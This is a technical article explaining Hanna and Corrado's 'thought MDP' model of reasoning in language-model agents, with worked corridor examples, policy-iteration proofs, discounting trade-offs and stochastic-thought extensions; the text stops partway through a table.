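# Reasoning before acting in language-model agents: when thoughts can be modelled as deterministic steps that leave the world unchanged

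## What does it mean to treat thinking as a step that leaves the world unchanged?

A thought Markov decision process, or thought MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that can reason before it acts. In this model, reasoning changes the agent's internal state but leaves the outside world unchanged and earns no reward. Hanna and Corrado (2025) introduced the model in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* to explain why trial-and-error training led large language models to write out long reasoning, even though the reasoning itself earned no reward.

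Treating thinking as a step that leaves the world unchanged is natural for a program that writes proofs or plays chess without a clock, but it suits a self-driving car poorly. Hanna and Corrado similarly consider the model reasonable for generating text and for board games, but problematic for autonomous driving. Many agents built from language models fall somewhere in between. They edit files, query databases and browse websites, and it takes some work to see which of the model's assumptions hold for them.

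### Tokens, contexts and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, called its context, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Because the probabilities depend on the context as well as the model's fixed weights, an intermediate result that the model writes down is available when it computes every later token. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought.

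To turn a model into an agent, a programmer wraps it in a harness, which is software that builds the context, runs the model's commands and adds the results to the context. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a simple version of the resulting loop. Its question-answering agent had three commands. It could search for a Wikipedia article and get the first five sentences, look up a string in the article, or finish with an answer. Between commands the model wrote thoughts, in which it split the question into parts, noted that a paragraph did not mention something, worked out that 1844 comes before 1989, or proposed a different search term.

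Yao and colleagues' formulation already contains most of the thought MDP. They enlarged the agent's action set $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ in $L$ is a thought. It does not affect the environment, so it produces no observation, and it only extends the context from $c_t$ to $(c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

They also tested whether the thoughts helped, by removing them from the examples in the prompt but keeping the commands. With thoughts, the language model PaLM-540B answered 27.4% of questions correctly on the HotpotQA benchmark, up from 25.7% without them, and 60.9% on FEVER, up from 58.9%. The failures are perhaps more informative than these small gains from a 2022 model. In a household text game, an agent without thoughts missed that a sink basin held no pepper shaker and kept issuing commands that could not work.

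### A decision process with ten cells

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard way to describe a problem of acting step by step. Hanna and Corrado illustrate their model with a corridor of ten cells that has a goal at the right-hand end, and the same corridor can also illustrate an ordinary MDP.

The state $s$ is the cell the agent stands in, and the actions are left and right. A transition function $p(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state; in the corridor, a move right always takes the agent one cell to the right. The reward function $r(s,a)$ is, say, 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for any other move, and the episode ends at the goal. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

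A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions, usually with probabilities attached. Its value from a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Hanna and Corrado use $\gamma = 0.9$. From the leftmost cell, the policy "always go right" reaches the goal on its ninth move. The first move adds no discount, so the reward is discounted eight times and the value is $0.9^8$, about 0.43. The policy "always go left" has value 0.

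### Adding thoughts

Formally, a thought MDP is an ordered list of eight entries. Five make up an ordinary MDP: the environment states $\mathcal{S}$, the environment actions $\mathcal{A}$, the transition function $p$, the reward function $r$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The other three are a set of thought states $\mathcal{T}$, a set of thought actions $\mathcal{C}$, and a thought transition function $p_{\mathcal{T}}$, which gives the probability of each next thought state, given the environment state, the current thought state and the thought action.

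The policy now takes both states as input and selects either an environment action or a thought action. It is written as $\pi: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{T} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{C})$, where $\Delta$ denotes probability distributions over a set. What happens next depends on the kind of action selected.

| | Environment action $a$ | Thought action $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next environment state | a draw from $p(s,a)$ | still $s$ |
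| Next thought state | still $\tau$ | a draw from $p_{\mathcal{T}}(s,\tau,c)$ |
| Reward | $r(s,a)$ | 0 |

Suppose the agent in the corridor has two thought states. In $\tau_0$ its policy is to go left, and in $\tau_1$ it is to go right. An agent that starts in the leftmost cell with thought state $\tau_0$ will bump against the wall forever and earn nothing. If it first takes the thought action that switches it to $\tau_1$, it is still in the leftmost cell and has earned nothing yet, but now it walks to the goal. The extra step discounts the reward once more, so the value is $0.9^9$, about 0.39. Thinking therefore gains 0.39 for an agent that would have gone left, but loses 0.04 for one that would have gone right anyway. Hanna and Corrado's theorems build on this contrast.

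The numbers depend on how thinking steps are discounted. Hanna and Corrado discount a thinking step as much as an acting step, but note that if a thought takes only $1/k$ as long as an action, one could use $\gamma^{1/k}$ instead. They also have the agent either think or act at each step, to stay close to work on language models. They suggest that a policy over pairs in $\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{C}$, which lets the agent think and act at the same time, might suit real-time domains better.

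Their analysis then needs three assumptions, the first of which is that thought transitions are deterministic. This means that for any $s$, $\tau$ and $c$, exactly one next thought state has probability 1. The result of a given thought is therefore fixed. For example, appending the token "seven" to a context always gives the old context plus "seven". The policy that picks the thoughts can still be random, so the same prompt can produce quite different reasoning on two runs. Hanna and Corrado adopt the assumption partly for simplicity and partly because they take it to be true of language-model agents. That is hard to dispute if each thought action is a single token, but much less obvious if one thought action means "consider the problem for a while".

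The second assumption is that no reward is negative. Otherwise an agent might think only to delay a punishment, and if every reward were negative, its best policy would be to think forever. The third is that from every state the agent has some chance of eventually reaching a positive reward. Without that chance, thinking and acting both have zero value, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

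The assumption that the environment does not change while the agent thinks is part of the transition rule itself, not this numbered list. Hanna and Corrado call this assumption a simplification.

### Which tokens are thoughts?

Fitting a language model to this scheme takes a little care because the usual way to describe text generation as an MDP mixes thoughts and environment in a single string of text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each new token is an action. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if a checker can extract a correct answer.

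Hanna and Corrado separate thoughts from actions by whether a token affects how the response is evaluated. Tokens that do are environment actions, and together with the query they make up the environment state. All other tokens are thought actions, and the ones already written make up the thought state. The number 42 can therefore be a thought in one place and an action in another. If someone adds "Let's think step by step" to a question and uses a parser to extract the final answer, the tokens the parser discards are thought actions.

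Whether text counts as thinking or acting therefore depends on the grader, and changing the grader can change the classification without changing a word of the text. Hanna and Corrado's main example, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), shows this more clearly than they acknowledge. DeepSeek-AI trained two models to put their reasoning between special tags. The first, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and for using the tags properly. The content of its reasoning was not graded, so it counts as thought in Hanna and Corrado's sense, though strictly the tags do not.

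R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek-AI trained the second model, R1, it therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. As a result, every word of the reasoning affects the evaluation. On a literal reading of the definition, almost all of R1's reasoning in this training consists of environment actions rather than thoughts.

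The line between thought and action would have shifted even without the language reward. In a later stage, DeepSeek-AI graded helpfulness on the final summary alone but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. The same sentence of reasoning would then count as a thought after a prompt from the helpfulness set and as an action after one from the safety set.

This is only a limited problem, since the language reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, and a thought that earns a small bonus for being in English still mostly counts as a thought. But earning no reward and leaving the world unchanged are different properties, and a step can have one without the other.

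When the model runs in a harness, a parser takes over much of the grader's role. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model only produces tokens and a separate program watches for a pattern, such as a pair of calculator tags, and turns the contents into actions. The words "delete the old files" have no effect in a chain of thought, but they do in a command block. If the parser matches a command that the model only quoted while reasoning, a thought becomes an action. Yue and colleagues prefer to build the boundary into the model by giving it extra actions outside its vocabulary. One of these might open the calculator, after which the model can use only the calculator's buttons until the calculator returns a result.

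The size of a step also matters. A half-written command has changed nothing in the world yet, though its tokens will affect what happens later. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by treating the complete response, reasoning and tool call together, as one action, on the grounds that the environment changes only when the response is finished. It therefore has no separate thought actions. This choice affects how much reasoning discounts later rewards. If every token counts as a step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a thousand tokens of reasoning shrink any later reward to almost nothing. Those tokens add no extra discounting when the whole response is one step, though the designer can still add a penalty for them.

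### Older relatives and current use

The idea of an action that changes only the agent is older than language models. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) traces it to a hypothetical agent that Littman discussed in 1993, which could write to its own external memory. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a cookie, but a force drags it downwards until it presses a button. The agent cannot see whether the force is on. If it has a single bit to write to, it can keep a record, and a policy that looks only at the current observation and the bit can solve the task.

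In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, two standard learning methods nevertheless failed to learn to use the bit consistently. The researchers think this is partly because the agent can record "force off" before it has gone near the button, and then act as if the way to the cookie were clear. The thought MDP allows the same error, because its definition does not require a thought state to be true.

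*Learning Policies with External Memory*, an earlier paper by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, considered whether an agent should write to memory and act in separate steps or at the same time. They usually preferred separate steps, because pairing every action with every possible memory content greatly increases the number of options. Each note then takes up a time step. They pointed out that most algorithms can cancel this loss by not discounting the memory actions, whereas Hanna and Corrado keep the discount. Memory-writing agents also take notes because part of the world is hidden from them, while the agent in a thought MDP sees the whole environment state and uses thoughts to change what it will do there.

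The division is now common in work on language agents. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) separates external actions from internal ones, and counts reasoning as an internal action that updates working memory. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, divides an agent's output into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which query a tool or change the environment. The two schemes classify messages to people differently. The first counts communicating with a human as an external action, while the second includes output meant for people to read in its text category. The first fits better here, because sending a message can have consequences that the agent can't undo.

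The most compact statement comes from a 2026 design for running agents inside companies. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, write the effect of a reasoning step $z$ as

$$T(s' \mid s, z) = \delta(s' - s)$$

where $\delta$ puts all the probability on the next state being the same as the present one. They keep this half of the thought MDP and drop the other half: in Auton the reward can depend on the reasoning, and can penalise wasted tokens or going round in circles. Auton's agent also has no choice about whether to think. At every step it first produces a reasoning trace and then an action conditioned on that trace.

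Read literally, the equation conflicts with the rest of Cao and colleagues' definitions. They include server load, network state and the user's session in the world state, and they say that reasoning takes wall-clock time. Server load changes while an agent thinks, but the equation implies that it stays fixed. A more charitable reading is that reasoning does not itself cause any change, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

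Four claims are bundled together in the thought MDP and its relatives, and an agent can satisfy some of them while breaking others:

1. The result of a thought is fixed. This is the first of Hanna and Corrado's assumptions, and it depends on what counts as one thought.
2. The thought state lasts when the agent acts. In the model $\tau$ carries over untouched through every environment action. In practice harnesses trim their contexts, and Auton's own runtime replaces older material with a summary when the context window fills up.
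3. Thoughts affect the action. Hanna and Corrado's informal definition of thinking requires it to lead to better actions, but the formal one only hands $\tau$ to the policy, which is free to ignore it. Cao and colleagues hold that conditioning on the trace ensures an informed action, which has the same gap.
4. The world stays still while the agent thinks. This can fail because the reasoning has side effects, or simply because other things are going on, as they are for a car in traffic.

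## What does the model predict about when an agent will think?

Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks, but that an agent that is still learning may benefit from thinking, because a thought can switch it to better behaviour that it already has. The way an agent improves its policy step by step explains how both results can be true.

### Policy iteration

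Policy iteration is a textbook method for finding the best policy in an MDP, and it alternates between two steps. The evaluation step works out the value of the current policy in every state. The improvement step then goes through the states and compares the available actions, on the supposition that the agent takes an action once and afterwards returns to its current policy. In each state, the policy switches to whichever action comes out best. In a thought MDP with deterministic thoughts, taking the option $x$ once is worth

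$$q_\pi(s,\tau,x)=\begin{cases} r(s,x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau)\right] & \text{if } x \text{ is an environment action}\\ \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought action}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau'$ is the thought state that the thought leads to.

*Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, proves that this procedure works. Each round gives a policy at least as good as the last in every state, and strictly better in some state unless the last was already optimal. Because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, the process must end at an optimal one.

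Nobody trains a language model by policy iteration, since it would mean evaluating every possible text. Hanna and Corrado use it because they regard essentially all model-free algorithms, which learn by trial and error without a model of the environment, as looser versions of it.

### The corridor, round by round

The corridor's cells are numbered from 1 to 10, with the goal in cell 10, and the agent starts with the same policy as before, which goes left in $\tau_0$ and right in $\tau_1$. From cell 5, an agent that walks right reaches the goal on its fifth move, which is worth $0.9^4$, about 0.656. If the agent thinks first, then walks right, it gets $0.9^5$, about 0.590. If it starts in $\tau_0$ and follows the initial policy, it gets 0.

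At cell 5 and $\tau_0$, the improvement step compares three actions. Going left is worth 0. Going right once is also worth 0, because the agent would arrive in cell 6 still in $\tau_0$ and turn back. Thinking is worth 0.590, because after one thought the agent completes the rest of the walk. The step therefore selects thinking.

The same holds in cells 1 to 8. Cell 9 is an exception, because there a single move to the right earns the reward of 1 at once, while thinking first would earn only 0.9. In the second round, cell 8 can rely on cell 9: moving right is worth 0.9 and thinking 0.81. After that, walking directly spreads leftwards by one cell per round. Hanna and Corrado show the policy after 1, 4 and 10 rounds, and the arithmetic for an agent in $\tau_0$ comes out like this:

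| Rounds | Thinks first in | Goes right at once in | Value in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no cell | no cell (goes left) | 0 |
| 1 | cells 1–8 | cell 9 | 0.590 |
| 4 | cells 1–5 | cells 6–9 | 0.590 |
| 10 | no cell | cells 1–9 | 0.656 |

Thinking appears almost everywhere in the first round, then survives only far from the goal, and finally disappears.

How quickly thinking disappears depends on how ties are broken. From the second round on, an agent in cell 5 can think and then walk, or step right and think in cell 6. Both plans involve one thought and five moves, so both are worth 0.590. In the table, the agent keeps its current choice when there is a tie, which fits Hanna and Corrado's description. But the textbook lets the programmer break ties arbitrarily. If ties went to moving right, every remaining cell would switch in the second round, and thinking would be gone after one round.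 So the example shows that thinking can appear and then disappear, but its gradual retreat towards the far end of the corridor comes from the tie-break.

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) provides some evidence for the same pattern in a less artificial setting. Labiosa and Hanna trained an agent for navigation tasks that could either act on a fast learned reflex or take time to use a planner. In one experiment, they kept training the reflex to imitate the planner's solutions. As the reflex improved, the agent called the planner less and moved towards acting on reflex alone. Unlike a thought in a thought MDP, their planner searches ahead, so the result parallels the corridor but doesn't test the theorems.

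### The best policy never thinks

Proposition 4 is that an optimal policy for a thought MDP takes no thought actions in any state. Hanna and Corrado prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ does think in environment state $s$ and thought state $\tau$.
2. Thoughts earn nothing, so an optimal policy can't think forever. After some number $k$ of thoughts it reaches a thought state $\tilde\tau$ in which it acts.
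3. The world has stood still in the meantime, so $v_{\pi^*}(s,\tau)=\gamma^k v_{\pi^*}(s,\tilde\tau)$.
4. The agent could take that same action straight away and avoid the factor $\gamma^k$. It would then do better than the optimal policy, which is impossible.

The last step has a small gap. If the agent acts straight away, it carries $\tau$ into the next environment state, not $\tilde\tau$, and its policy there may differ. But neither the environment nor the rewards depend on the thought state, so whatever an agent can achieve from $(s',\tilde\tau)$ it can also achieve from $(s',\tau)$ by doing the same things. An optimal policy is optimal from every state, so it does equally well from both.

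Closing the gap depends on an assumption that Hanna and Corrado do not list. The policy must be able to choose any action in each state, regardless of what it chooses in other states, as if it were a table with a separate entry for each state. For a language model, one such policy would immediately write down the answer to every mathematics problem. That policy exists mathematically, but a network of fixed size may have no weights that produce it.

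The proof also needs $\gamma$ to be below 1, but nearly all language-model training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A correct answer then receives the same reward after ten thousand tokens of reasoning as after ten. In that case, Proposition 4 shows only that some optimal policy doesn't think, and many policies that do think may be equally good. The assumption that thoughts are deterministic matters little here. If the results of thoughts were random, the delay would be random too, but any delay would still reduce the discounted reward.

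The assumption that rewards are non-negative is important because discounting shrinks later rewards towards zero, which is bad for an agent that expects a gain and good for one that expects a loss. Suppose that every move in the corridor gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal only ends the episode, a common way to encourage speed. From the leftmost cell, the nine moves to the goal are worth about −6.1, while thinking forever is worth 0. The best policy is therefore to stay in the first cell and think forever, which is not the intended behaviour.

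Hanna and Corrado rule this out by assuming that no reward is negative. (Their formula requires every reward to be above zero, but this must be a slip, since most moves in their own corridor have zero reward.) The assumption is stronger than necessary. If opening a door gives a reward of −0.1 and the next move gives 1, the agent still has no reason to stall, because it expects a gain overall. The argument requires only that the optimal value be positive in every state. Non-negative rewards guarantee this when combined with the third assumption, that the agent can always reach some positive reward.

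Another remedy is to penalize thinking as well as acting. Labiosa and Hanna penalize their agent by 1 for each action, and also for planning, in proportion to how far ahead it plans. The agent must then carry out the plan, so it can't avoid acting by thinking instead.

### What has to be true for a thought to win

Theorem 5 concerns an agent whose policy $\pi$ is not yet optimal. If $\pi$ chooses to act in $(s,\tau)$, and the improvement step replaces that action with a thought leading to $\tau'$, then $v_\pi(s,\tau')>v_\pi(s,\tau)$, which means that the new thought state already had a higher value than the original one under the old policy.

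The proof is short. The thought won the comparison, so $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$ is greater than the worth of every environment action. One of those actions is the one that the old policy took, and its worth is by definition $v_\pi(s,\tau)$. Therefore

$$v_\pi(s,\tau) < \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') < v_\pi(s,\tau').$$

The second inequality uses non-negative rewards and a discount factor below 1. When $\gamma=1$, the first inequality is already the conclusion, so Theorem 5 still holds in the setting where Proposition 4 mostly fails. The formula for the thought's worth depends on the environment staying in $s$. If the environment changed during the thought, the agent would also have to compare different environment states. Because thoughts are deterministic, the thought has a single result, $\tau'$. If results were random, the theorem would hold for the average over them, but some results could leave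 the agent worse off.

Ties are again a problem. If the agent goes left in both thought states, then left, right and thinking are all worth 0 in most cells, and an arbitrary tie-break could select a thought that gains nothing. The third assumption does not prevent this, because it requires only that some policy can reach a reward, and the current policy may not. Hanna and Corrado's proof avoids the problem by assuming the thought is strictly better than every action.

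Thinking is the best action only if it leads to a better thought state, but a better thought state isn't always enough. In cell 9, switching to $\tau_1$ would raise the agent's value from 0 to 1, but the agent steps right without thinking because stepping right is even better.

Whether thinking appears depends on the agent's starting policy. If all its thought states lead to the same behaviour, the agent gains nothing by moving between them, and trial and error won't teach it to think, however long it runs, unless its behaviour in those states first starts to differ for some other reason. The model's notion of thinking is more modest than the word suggests. A thought selects among sub-policies the agent already has, without working anything out, and it counts as an improvement whenever the selected one earns more reward.

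### Longer chains, and when to stop

Corollary 8 extends the theorem to consecutive thoughts. If one improvement step selects a thought leading from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, and also one leading from $\tau'$ to $\tau''$, then

$$v_\pi(s,\tau'')>v_\pi(s,\tau')>v_\pi(s,\tau).$$

The proof applies Theorem 5 twice, so it inherits all of that theorem's assumptions.

Based on these results, Hanna and Corrado interpret a thought as a local policy improvement. A thought changes what the agent does for the rest of the episode without changing the policy itself, whereas an improvement step in training permanently changes what the agent does in every state. Search methods in game-playing programs similarly refine the choice of a single move, but they do so by looking ahead at possible futures, which a thought need not do.

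In their abstract, Hanna and Corrado describe thought actions as "equivalent" to choosing a step of policy improvement. This seems too strong to me, because the theorem covers only thoughts that the improvement step selects, and an agent partway through training can also take thoughts that make its position worse. "Local" needs a qualification too, since the new thought state lasts after the agent moves. In the corridor, for example, one thought in cell 1 corrects all nine moves.

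If each selected thought improves matters, the discount is what gives the agent in the model a reason to stop thinking. It should think once more only if $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$ exceeds what it would get by acting now. Suppose that, before discounting, acting at once is worth 0.50, acting after one thought 0.70, after two 0.80 and after three 0.85. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first thought is worthwhile (0.63 against 0.50), and the second barely is (0.72 against 0.70). The third is not (0.765 against 0.80), so the agent acts after two thoughts, even though a third would have led to a better action. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would take the third thought too (0.84 against 0.80).

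This limits how long thinking can be worthwhile. A chain of $n$ thoughts is worthwhile only if the value at the end, multiplied by $\gamma^n$, exceeds the value of acting now. If the total reward is at most 1, acting now is worth 0.5, and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is six thoughts. With the same reward values, a thousand one-token thoughts could be worthwhile only if $\gamma$ were above 0.9993.

Rules of this kind are much older than thought MDPs. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied an agent that can run simulations before it chooses, losing a fixed amount of utility $c$ for each one. They proved that the best policy's average number of simulations is at most the gain from perfect information divided by $c$. If perfect information would raise expected utility by 0.3 and $c$ is 0.01, the average can't exceed 30.

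With a discount, each thought takes away a tenth of the reward the agent expects, which is 0.08 when it expects 0.8 but only 0.01 when it expects 0.1. An agent in a nearly hopeless position therefore loses very little by thinking. A fixed penalty for each thought would subtract the same amount whatever the agent expected, so that agent might do better to act right away.

Hay and colleagues also found that a rule which looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. A single round of improvement can make the same mistake and miss chains of thought that repeated rounds find. Suppose that acting at once is worth 0.5 in $\tau_0$, 0.5 in $\tau_1$, and 0.9 in $\tau_2$, and that the agent must pass through $\tau_1$ to reach $\tau_2$. In the first round, thinking in $\tau_0$ is worth only 0.45, so the agent acts there. In $\tau_1$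 it learns to think, which raises the value of $\tau_1$ to 0.81. In the second round, thinking in $\tau_0$ is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so the agent now thinks in $\tau_0$ as well.

The example also shows that Corollary 8 does not guarantee that a half-finished chain of thought gives a better answer than no chain at all. By the second round, the values rise along the chain from 0.5 to 0.81 to 0.9, as the corollary requires. But the 0.81 includes the benefit of the thought still to come. If the agent had to act after its first thought, it would do no better than before.

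With $\gamma=1$, the stopping rule no longer penalises delay, so any gain justifies another thought. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models with a discount on the reasoning tokens only, leaving the reward for correct formatting undiscounted. On mathematics benchmarks, this shortened responses considerably while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

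Their theory also deals with the awkward assumption behind Proposition 4, since they compare only policies in a restricted set, such as those a given model can carry out. They proved that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set, which may well be one that thinks, has the highest success rate in the set and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses.

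The discount factor $\gamma$ may need to be very close to 1. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions correctly with 200 tokens or 92% with 1,000. Training would favour the longer policy only if $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.99997, and below that it would favour the shorter, less accurate one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a suitable value exists for any finite collection of problems, but it depends on the problems and on the set of policies, so no single value works in every case.

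### Finding the good thought by trial and error

Policy iteration considers every option in every state, including thoughts that the agent would never have tried. A real learner has to come across a good thought before training can reinforce it. Proposition 7 addresses this using a measure of difficulty from *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023).

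They analysed a simple algorithm that builds a policy one time step after another. At each step it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each sequence with $m$ episodes of random play, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2A^km$ steps of experience, or $T^2A^H$ with $H=k+\log_A m$. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

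The measure does reasonably well in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues computed it for 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games and levels from other game benchmarks. Bounds based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience that PPO, a popular learning algorithm, needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. They also found that the effective horizon predicted how much a pre-trained starting policy would help, which is the kind of question Hanna and Corrado have in mind.

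For tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal, the effective horizon is at most

$$1+\log_A\frac{\log 2T}{p},$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on the chance that the starting policy reaches the goal after any given action in any given state. Now take an agent with two thought states. Let $p_0$ be this lower bound if it stays in $\tau_0$, and $p_1$ the bound if it stays in $\tau_1$. Let $p_c$ be the least chance, in any state, that an agent in $\tau_0$ takes the thought that leads to $\tau_1$. By Proposition 7, thinking lowers the upper limit on the effective horizon if

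$$p_c\cdot p_1>p_0.$$

An agent in $\tau_0$ can reach the goal by first switching to $\tau_1$ and then succeeding from there, which happens with probability at least $p_cp_1$. If $p_cp_1$ is larger than $p_0$, it can replace $p_0$ in the formula, and the larger value makes the limit smaller.

For instance, suppose the agent succeeds one time in a thousand from $\tau_0$ and half the time from $\tau_1$, and takes the right thought one time in ten. Then $p_cp_1$ is 0.05, fifty times $p_0$. Substituting the formula into $T^2A^H$ gives a bound of $T^2A\log(2T)/p$ on the experience needed, so the bound also falls by a factor of fifty. Strictly, the thought also counts as an additional action, which in the corridor raises $A$ from 2 to 3 and so increases the bound by a factor of 1.5. For a language model, $A$ doesn't increase, because the model thinks and answers with the same vocabulary.

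Proposition 7 has the most demanding assumptions of the four results. The whole environment must be deterministic, not just the thoughts, because Laidlaw and colleagues proved their bounds only for that case. The task must give rewards only for reaching a goal. The probabilities must hold in every state, so $p_1$ is useless if there is even one state from which the good sub-policy has no real chance of success. The proposition also lowers only an upper bound on the difficulty, and the real difficulty may already have been well below that bound.

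Still, the condition captures a limit on learning from one's own attempts that Theorem 5 leaves out. In the corridor, the initial policy in $\tau_0$ is always to go left, so $p_c$ is zero. Policy iteration switches to $\tau_1$ in its first round anyway, but an agent that learned only from its own attempts would never make the switch and would keep walking into the wall.

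## Does the same thought always lead to the same next state?

For a language model that writes one token at a time, the same thought does always lead to the same next state, almost by definition, and all the chance lies in which token the model picks. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, give probability 1 to the old text with the chosen token on the end, and probability 0 to every other text. In the notation of the thought MDP, the next thought state is

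$$\tau'=\tau\oplus c$$

where $\oplus$ joins one piece of text to another. The first assumption of Hanna and Corrado therefore holds at this level. It can fail if the agent decides only whether to think, and something else decides what the thought will say.

### Choosing the words, or only asking for them

Making a step longer does not by itself make the transition random. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as a whole sentence, *Attention as a Compass* (2025) allows a sentence or a paragraph, and *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses a coherent segment of reasoning. The transition is deterministic in all three because the action is the text itself, and adding a given text to a given context can have only one result.

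Now suppose that a controller can choose only between "act" and "think more", and that a language model writes a paragraph whenever the controller chooses to think more. The controller doesn't choose the words, so it faces a random result. To find the probability of each result, take every string of tokens $y$ that leads to it, multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each string, and add up the products:

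$$p_{\mathcal{T}}(\tau' \mid s,\tau,\text{think})=\sum_{y\,:\,\tau\oplus y\,\in\,\tau'}\;\prod_{k}\pi(y_k \mid s,\tau,y_{<k})$$

Here $\tau'$ stands for a group of texts that have the same effect on the agent. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents that operate phones, uses the same product for the probability of a model's whole output. A deterministic parser then turns the output into a command, so the probability of each command is the same kind of sum, taken over the outputs that produce it.

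In the corridor example, suppose a thought consists of two tokens. The first is "Go" with probability 0.6 or "Walk" with probability 0.4. The second is "right" with probability 0.9 after "Go" and 0.65 after "Walk".

| Thought | Probability | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| "Go right" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | heads for the goal |
| "Walk right" | 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26 | heads for the goal |
| "Go left" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | heads away from it |
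| "Walk left" | 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 | heads away from it |

At the token level, only the model's choices are random here, while for the controller, "think more" is a single action that leads to $\tau_1$ with probability 0.8 and to $\tau_0$ with probability 0.2. The two descriptions give the same values, provided that the longer step is discounted once for each token and the agent behaves the same way after "Go right" as after "Walk right".

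They differ in what learning can change. An improvement step over tokens can select "right" as the second token, whereas an improvement step for the controller can only choose between thinking, with the 80% chance unchanged, and not thinking.

Determinism at the level of tokens also guarantees less than it seems to, because the policy still samples the tokens that follow. Suppose an improvement step selects "Go" as the first token. By Theorem 5, the text ending in "Go" has a higher value than the text before it. But that value is an average over whatever the current policy writes next, including the one time in ten that it writes "left".

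### The theorems with random results

If a thought can have several results, its worth is the discounted average of their values:

$$q_\pi(s,\tau,c)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim p_{\mathcal{T}}(s,\tau,c)}\left[v_\pi(s,\tau')\right]$$

Proposition 4, that an optimal policy never thinks, still holds after this change, and its proof gets shorter. An optimal agent can get the same expected return, $v^*(s)$, from every thought state. It could use random thoughts to randomize its actions, but this gains nothing for an agent that sees the whole state of an MDP. Every possible result of a thought therefore has value $v^*(s)$, so the thought itself has value $\gamma v^*(s)$. This is less than $v^*(s)$, because $v^*(s)$ is positive and $\gamma$ is below 1, so some environment action must be better.

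Theorem 5 survives as a statement about averages. If the improvement step replaces an action with a thought, then

$$v_\pi(s,\tau)<\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s,\tau')\right]<\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s,\tau')\right].$$

At least one possible result must be better than the original thought state, but others may be worse. Suppose acting now is worth 0.5, and a thought leads to a state worth 0.9 four times in five and to one worth 0.1 otherwise. The thought is worth 0.74 on average, or 0.67 after the discount, so the improvement step selects it. But one time in five, the agent ends up much worse off than if it had acted immediately.

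Corollary 8 weakens in the same way. The value rises on average with each selected thought in a chain, but it can fall at any particular one. This seems closer to real chains of thought, since a model can start from a sound idea and then make an arithmetic mistake.

### Thinking again, and comparing drafts

Repeating a thought from the same state is useful only if its result is random, because a fixed result would be identical the second time. When the result is random, the second attempt is a new draw, which the agent can use in two ways.

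One is to retry after a bad result. In the example above, suppose that an agent in the bad state repeats the thought, with the same odds each time, until it gets the good result. The value $v$ of the bad state then satisfies $v=0.9\,(0.8\times0.9+0.2\,v)$, which gives about 0.79 instead of 0.1. This requires a policy that treats the bad state differently from the good one, so the agent has to notice that its reasoning has gone wrong. It also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is doubtful if the faulty reasoning is still in the context and the model carries on from it.

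The other way is to write several drafts and keep the best. In the same example, the worth of doing so depends on whether the drafts come one after another, each adding a step of delay, or all at once:

| Drafts | Chance that at least one is good | Worth if written in turn | Worth if written at once |
|---|---|---|---|
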